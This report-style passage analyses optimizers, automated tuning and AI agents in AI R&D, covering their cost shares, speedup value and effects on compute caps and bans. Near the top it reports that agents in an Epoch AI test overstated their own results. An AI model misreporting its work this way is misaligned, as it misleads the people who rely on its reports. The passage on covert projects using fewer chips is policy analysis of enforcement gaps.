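Inventing a new training method is still much harder for agents than tuning an existing one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents tried to match a recent human invention they had not seen. The invention was a method that lets a model learn from its own mistakes. The best attempts by recent frontier models achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. The agents' reports also overstated their results. A team that lets an agent tune its training should therefore rerun the best settings itself, on data the agent has not used for selection.

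### General models as tuners

Narrow AI usually means a system built for one kind of task. TPE, Vizier's search algorithm and VeLO are narrow in this sense, but autoresearch is not, because it works with any general coding agent. AlphaEvolve likewise uses Gemini, a general model, to improve Gemini's own training. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. Savings from agents like these are evidence of what general models, rather than narrow tools, can do for AI development.

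Some systems fall between general models and narrow algorithms. Guo and colleagues trained a general model for a single job. In Centaur, a narrow algorithm runs the search and a general model makes suggestions. Centaur matched TPE even with a language model of 0.8 billion parameters.

TPE needs almost no compute to choose a trial, while an agent may read thousands of words of code and logs each time. The agent's extra compute is small next to a trial that uses hundreds of GPUs, but it can matter when each trial takes five minutes on one GPU.

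## What do these savings amount to for the largest models?

The largest developers spend most of their research compute on experiments, so a faster final run saves only a few percent of that budget. That is still far more money than they could save on tuning trials or on the engineers who do the tuning. For a university group training a small model, the final run costs almost nothing and the largest cost is people's time.

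### How developers' costs divide

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how three developers divide their research and development (R&D) compute. They based the figures for OpenAI on reports of its spending, and those for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, on documents the companies published before going public.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
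|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. It also includes the test runs that prepare for a final run, which Epoch AI doesn't count in its estimate of final-run costs. Tuning costs therefore fall in this larger share.

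These estimates are rough. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% if we exclude its Hailuo video models, whose training compute is especially uncertain. The shares are also measured in dollars. Final runs probably account for a larger share of arithmetic operations than of dollars, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

Staff costs are harder to separate. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites press reports that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025 and paid close to half of that to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. The rest covered other suppliers and sales as well as salaries, so staff probably accounted for much less than half of the total.

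AI agents are a new cost. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much its researchers use them. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year, although OpenAI's own cost is probably lower than the list price. Agent use has also been growing very quickly, as Emberson describes in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

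OpenAI estimates that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without human help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, though this figure depends partly on which tasks researchers chose to delegate. Delegating this monitoring saves staff hours and could also save compute. If a $1 billion run takes 90 days, each day costs about $11 million, so noticing a failure a day earlier could be worth more than the salaries of the people who would have watched the run.

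In OpenAI's survey for the same report, the median researcher would have given up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep frontier coding agents. The question was hypothetical, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports only 101 respondents. Still, the answers suggest that researchers at a company with a great deal of compute value the labor savings highly.

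### Two budgets

The earlier formula for total compute, T = K + F/s, gives very different results for a small and a large project. These are the assumptions for each:

| Assumption | University group, 100-million-parameter model | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Final run with default settings, F | $15 | $1 billion |
| Tuning cost, K | $450 (30 full-length trials) | $50 million (5% of F) |
| Staff time for tuning | $1,000 (20 hours at $50) | $10 million (20 engineers for half a year, at $1 million a year each) |

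The $15 is based on 10 billion training tokens, or 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, at $2.25 per hour for an Nvidia H800 that achieves 25% of its peak speed. Both values are in the middle of the ranges that Denain and Wu assume. The 5% for the large developer is within the 1–7% range from the Kakao and GPT-3 examples. The $1 billion, the number of trials and the staff costs are invented.

| Result | University group | Large developer |
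|---|---|---|
| T at s = 1.1 | $463.60 | $959 million |
| T at s = 1.3 | $461.50 | $819 million |
| T at s = 1.4 | $460.70 | $764 million |
| Saved on the final run at s = 1.1 | $1.40 | $91 million |
| Saved on the final run at s = 1.3 | $3.50 | $231 million |
| Saved on the final run at s = 1.4 | $4.30 | $286 million |
| Saved by halving the trials | $225 | $25 million |
| Saved by halving the staff time | $500 | $5 million |

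The university group can't reduce its compute bill by tuning for a single run, because the trials cost 30 times as much as the run. It tunes to get a better model or a fair experiment. A tool that halves the staff time saves over 100 times as much money as a 1.4x speedup. If the group counts students' time as free, halving the trials saves the most.

For the large developer, even s = 1.1 saves $91 million on the final run. That is nine times the entire staff cost of tuning, so the staff estimate could be several times too low without changing the result. The $50 million tuning cost matters more, because it uses up more than half of the saving and T falls by only $41 million. But a careful developer would have tuned AdamW anyway. If that would also have cost $50 million, changing the optimizer saves the full $91 million.

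A developer that already uses Muon has much less to gain. Celo2's learned network saved about 0.3% of compute compared with Muon on a small model. The same percentage of a $1 billion run would be $3 million.

These savings are small compared with the whole research budget. If final runs take 9.6% of R&D compute, a developer with a $1 billion final run spends about $10.4 billion on R&D compute in total. A 1.3x speedup on the final run saves 2.2% of that total. At MiniMax's higher share, it saves 5.2%.

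A better optimizer can also shorten experiments. If half of the remaining R&D compute went to training runs that gained the same speedup, the total saving would be about 13%. The saving could easily be lower, because generating synthetic data doesn't use an optimizer, and many experiments run for a fixed number of tokens regardless of the loss.

The risk of failure also limits how readily a developer will change a working method. Suppose a new optimizer has a probability p of ruining the run, and the developer then has to repeat the whole run with AdamW. The expected cost is F/s + pF, which is below F only if

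p < 1 − 1/s

At a speedup of s = 1.1, the new optimizer is worth using only if the chance of failure is below 9%. At s = 1.4, the limit is 29%. Real failures usually waste less compute than this assumes, because engineers notice most of them early and can restart from a saved model. Even so, a small chance of failure could cancel out a speedup of 1.1.

Epoch AI suggests that companies with the most compute may therefore stick to proven methods, while companies with less have more reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of compute. The public record on Muon fits this pattern, since two Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, were among the first to report using it on very large models. But the largest American developers disclose little about their optimizers, so they may have switched too.

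### What a speedup is worth in months

If the compute used for the largest training runs grows g-fold each year, it grows by a factor of g^(t/12) in t months. Setting this equal to the speedup gives the time a developer would otherwise have to wait for the same effective compute:

t = 12 · ln s / ln g

The usual estimate of g is 4.1, a 2024 figure for notable models that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) cite in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Growth has been less regular since then. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT until GPT-5 broke the pattern. Epoch AI expects training compute to return to its earlier trend, though perhaps not for long.

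The table also shows two lower rates of growth:

| Speedup | g = 4.1 | g = 3 | g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.8 months | 1.0 months | 1.7 months |
| 1.3 | 2.2 months | 2.9 months | 4.5 months |
| 1.4 | 2.9 months | 3.7 months | 5.8 months |

At the usual rate, the best optimizers are equivalent to about one to three months of compute growth. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving on Gemini's training time equals about two and a half days. If compute increases 100-fold between GPT generations, a speedup of 1.4 is about 7% of the way to the next generation on a logarithmic scale.

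A speedup is worth more time when compute grows slowly. Epoch AI argues that scaling can continue only if the total supply of AI compute grows faster than it does now, although companies' capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If supply doesn't speed up, g will fall, and the same 1.4x speedup could be worth half a year instead of three months.

These months are a one-time gain. Switching from AdamW to Muon puts a developer a fixed amount ahead of where it would have been, and getting further ahead requires another new optimizer.

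### Optimizers' share of past progress

One widely cited estimate is that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

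The choice of optimizer made less than a 2x difference, and common learning-rate schedules differed very little. The gains also overlapped, since multiplying them would give a combined improvement of 21.7x over an LSTM, but the measured improvement was 7.9x.

Similar overlap could reduce the gain from combining the tools in this report. In favorable tests, Muon and separate settings for each part of a model each sped up training by a factor of about 1.3, which would multiply to 1.69 if the gains were independent. If they overlapped as much as the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested, the combined speedup would be about 1.4.

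Most of the historical gain came from elsewhere. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9x at a fairly high loss to 29x at a lower one. They extended this trend to the training budgets of 2023 and added estimates for other changes:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352x |
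| Better split between parameters and data (Chinchilla) | 3.7x |
| All other changes counted | 2.6x |
| Total | about 3,360x |

Because these gains multiply, a fair way to compare them is by their logarithms. On this scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the total. Even a twofold gain from optimizers would be only about 9% of the logarithm of 3,360, or 7% of the logarithm of 22,000.

These shares depend on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, so a small error in the trend becomes a large one at 2023 compute budgets. The shares are also uncertain because, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge, LSTMs or older optimizers might have done better with hyperparameters that nobody has found.

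A simple calculation for Muon gives a similar answer. AdamW appeared in 2017 and Muon in 2024, so Muon's 1.4x speedup over AdamW averages about 5% a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts total algorithmic progress at about 3x a year, and 5% a year is about a twenty-fifth of that on a logarithmic scale.

Optimizers that tolerate larger batches also save time, so counting only compute may understate their value. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained by plain gradient descent with batches over 128.

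Tuning may also have had a large indirect effect. The Chinchilla result corrected earlier advice from Kaplan and colleagues to put more compute into parameters and less into data. According to later work that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the error arose partly because the small experiments all used the same warmup length. Other causes included the small size of the models and how the experimenters counted parameters. Poor tuning of small models therefore contributed to a mistake whose correction, by the estimate above, gave a 3.7x gain at 2023 budgets, more than any optimizer speedup.

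### Lower bills or larger models

A developer can use a more efficient method to reach the same capability with less compute or a higher capability with the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures algorithmic progress both ways. The two budgets above are based on reaching the same capability with less compute, but large developers seem to prefer a higher capability with the same compute.

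OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more. Commitments this large make it unlikely that a developer would respond to a 1.3x speedup by buying less compute. They don't prove that efficiency causes higher spending, because they also pay for serving users and spending would have risen without any new optimizer.

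If a company has already committed to pay for chips, finishing a run early saves it no money unless it can rent the chips to someone else. It will probably use the spare chip time for more experiments or a larger model.

If the developer keeps the final run at $1 billion, a speedup of 1.3 lets it train a model with about 14% more parameters on 14% more text. The loss then falls by about 1.3% at the usual exponent of 0.05, or by 0.5% at the exponent of about 0.02 implied for Chinchilla. Users might not notice one such change, but several together could make a clear difference.

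The university group, too, probably spends any money it saves on more experiments. Its final run costs only $15, so it matters more that a student can finish a project sooner or test more ideas.

### A cap on training compute

Some proposed rules for AI would limit the number of operations a developer may use to train one model. A faster optimizer weakens such a limit. Under a limit of 10²⁶ operations, a developer with a 1.3x speedup over AdamW could train a model as good as one that would take 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations with AdamW. To offset the gain, a regulator would have to lower the limit to about 7.7 × 10²⁵.

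Optimizers are only a small part of this problem. If total algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, a regulator would have to cut the limit to a third every year to hold capability constant. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly argues that as training becomes more efficient, inspectors have to monitor more of the world's compute to detect a model of a given capability.

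A cap could also make tuning much more attractive. If the cap applies only to the final run, a developer at the legal limit can't buy more training for that run, so it may be willing to spend far more on trials than the usual break-even limit. Apple's search for separate module settings used much more compute than it saved on the billion-parameter run, but a speedup of 1.3 might be worth that much compute to such a developer.

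A regulator could avoid this by counting all the compute that contributed to a model, including trials, discarded copies from population-based training and the meta-training of a learned optimizer. But it would then have to audit experiments as well as final runs, and experiments and other research account for roughly 80–90% of R&D compute spending in the estimates above. It would also have to decide how to divide a trial's compute among the models that later use its results.

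However, Gundlach and colleagues find that the largest past improvements gave their full benefit only with a lot of compute, and would have looked modest in small experiments. A cap might therefore slow algorithmic progress as well as limit model size, especially if it also restricted large experiments.

Optimizers are a likely exception. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, Adam's advantage over plain gradient descent stayed about the same as compute grew. The studies of Muon suggest that this does not hold for newer optimizers. If it does hold, researchers could find and test new optimizers on small models, then use them just below the cap, and optimizers would make up a larger share of the progress that remained.

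### Bans on autonomous general systems

Another kind of rule would limit what a system can do. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre opposes building AI that combines high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. An optimizer such as VeLO or Celo2 lacks this combination because it only computes changes to a model's weights. A ban on such systems would therefore leave companies free to develop better optimizers and search algorithms.

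This gap would matter most if someone tried to break the ban in secret. At a speedup of 1.3, a hidden project that needed 10,000 chips would need only about 7,700 to finish in the same time, and a smaller cluster is easier to hide. Researchers could also keep improving optimizers legally for years, and anyone who later abandoned the ban could use all those improvements at once. Monitoring chips would not reveal this research, since Celo2's meta-training took only 4.5 GPU-hours.

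There are stronger reasons to think the gap is small. A ban would still cover the finished model, however efficiently the developer trained it. The speedups measured so far equal only a few months of compute growth, and the code for Muon is already public. Optimizers and other narrow tools would have to improve a lot to make a ban much harder to enforce.

General agents probably speed up AI development much more than better optimizers do. The Rundown AI reports that METR, an independent evaluation group, measured Anthropic's recent improvement on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. A year at that rate would bring almost 11 extra months of progress, compared with one to three months of compute growth from a better optimizer. The two figures measure different things,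 and METR's evidence didn't come from a controlled experiment, but the difference is large.

OpenAI's researchers also credited the company's coding agent, Codex, with helping to produce key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. Whether a ban would cover such agents depends on where it set the thresholds for autonomy, generality and intelligence. That decision would affect training speed far more than the ban's exemption for narrow tools such as learned optimizers.

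### Restricting the research itself

A government could try to close the gap by directly restricting research on training efficiency, but this would be hard to enforce for optimizers. Muon's central calculation takes a few lines of code, and researchers can test a new formula on a single GPU. The same optimizers also train models for speech recognition and medical scans, so a broad restriction would affect many projects unrelated to large general models.

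Restricting publication might slow the spread of new methods, but it could not withdraw those already published. It would also do little to stop a large developer from making its own discoveries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that AI may automate this kind of research relatively early, and a company with capable agents would then depend less on other people's papers.

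Large-scale tests are easier to regulate than ideas. Since VeLO failed at 8 billion parameters, a developer would want to test a new optimizer in bigger experiments before risking an expensive run on it. The test proposed earlier to settle the dispute over Muon at 7 billion parameters would take about 10²³ operations and cost about $250,000 at the prices assumed above. But a rule strict enough to prevent such tests would also restrict much ordinary AI research.
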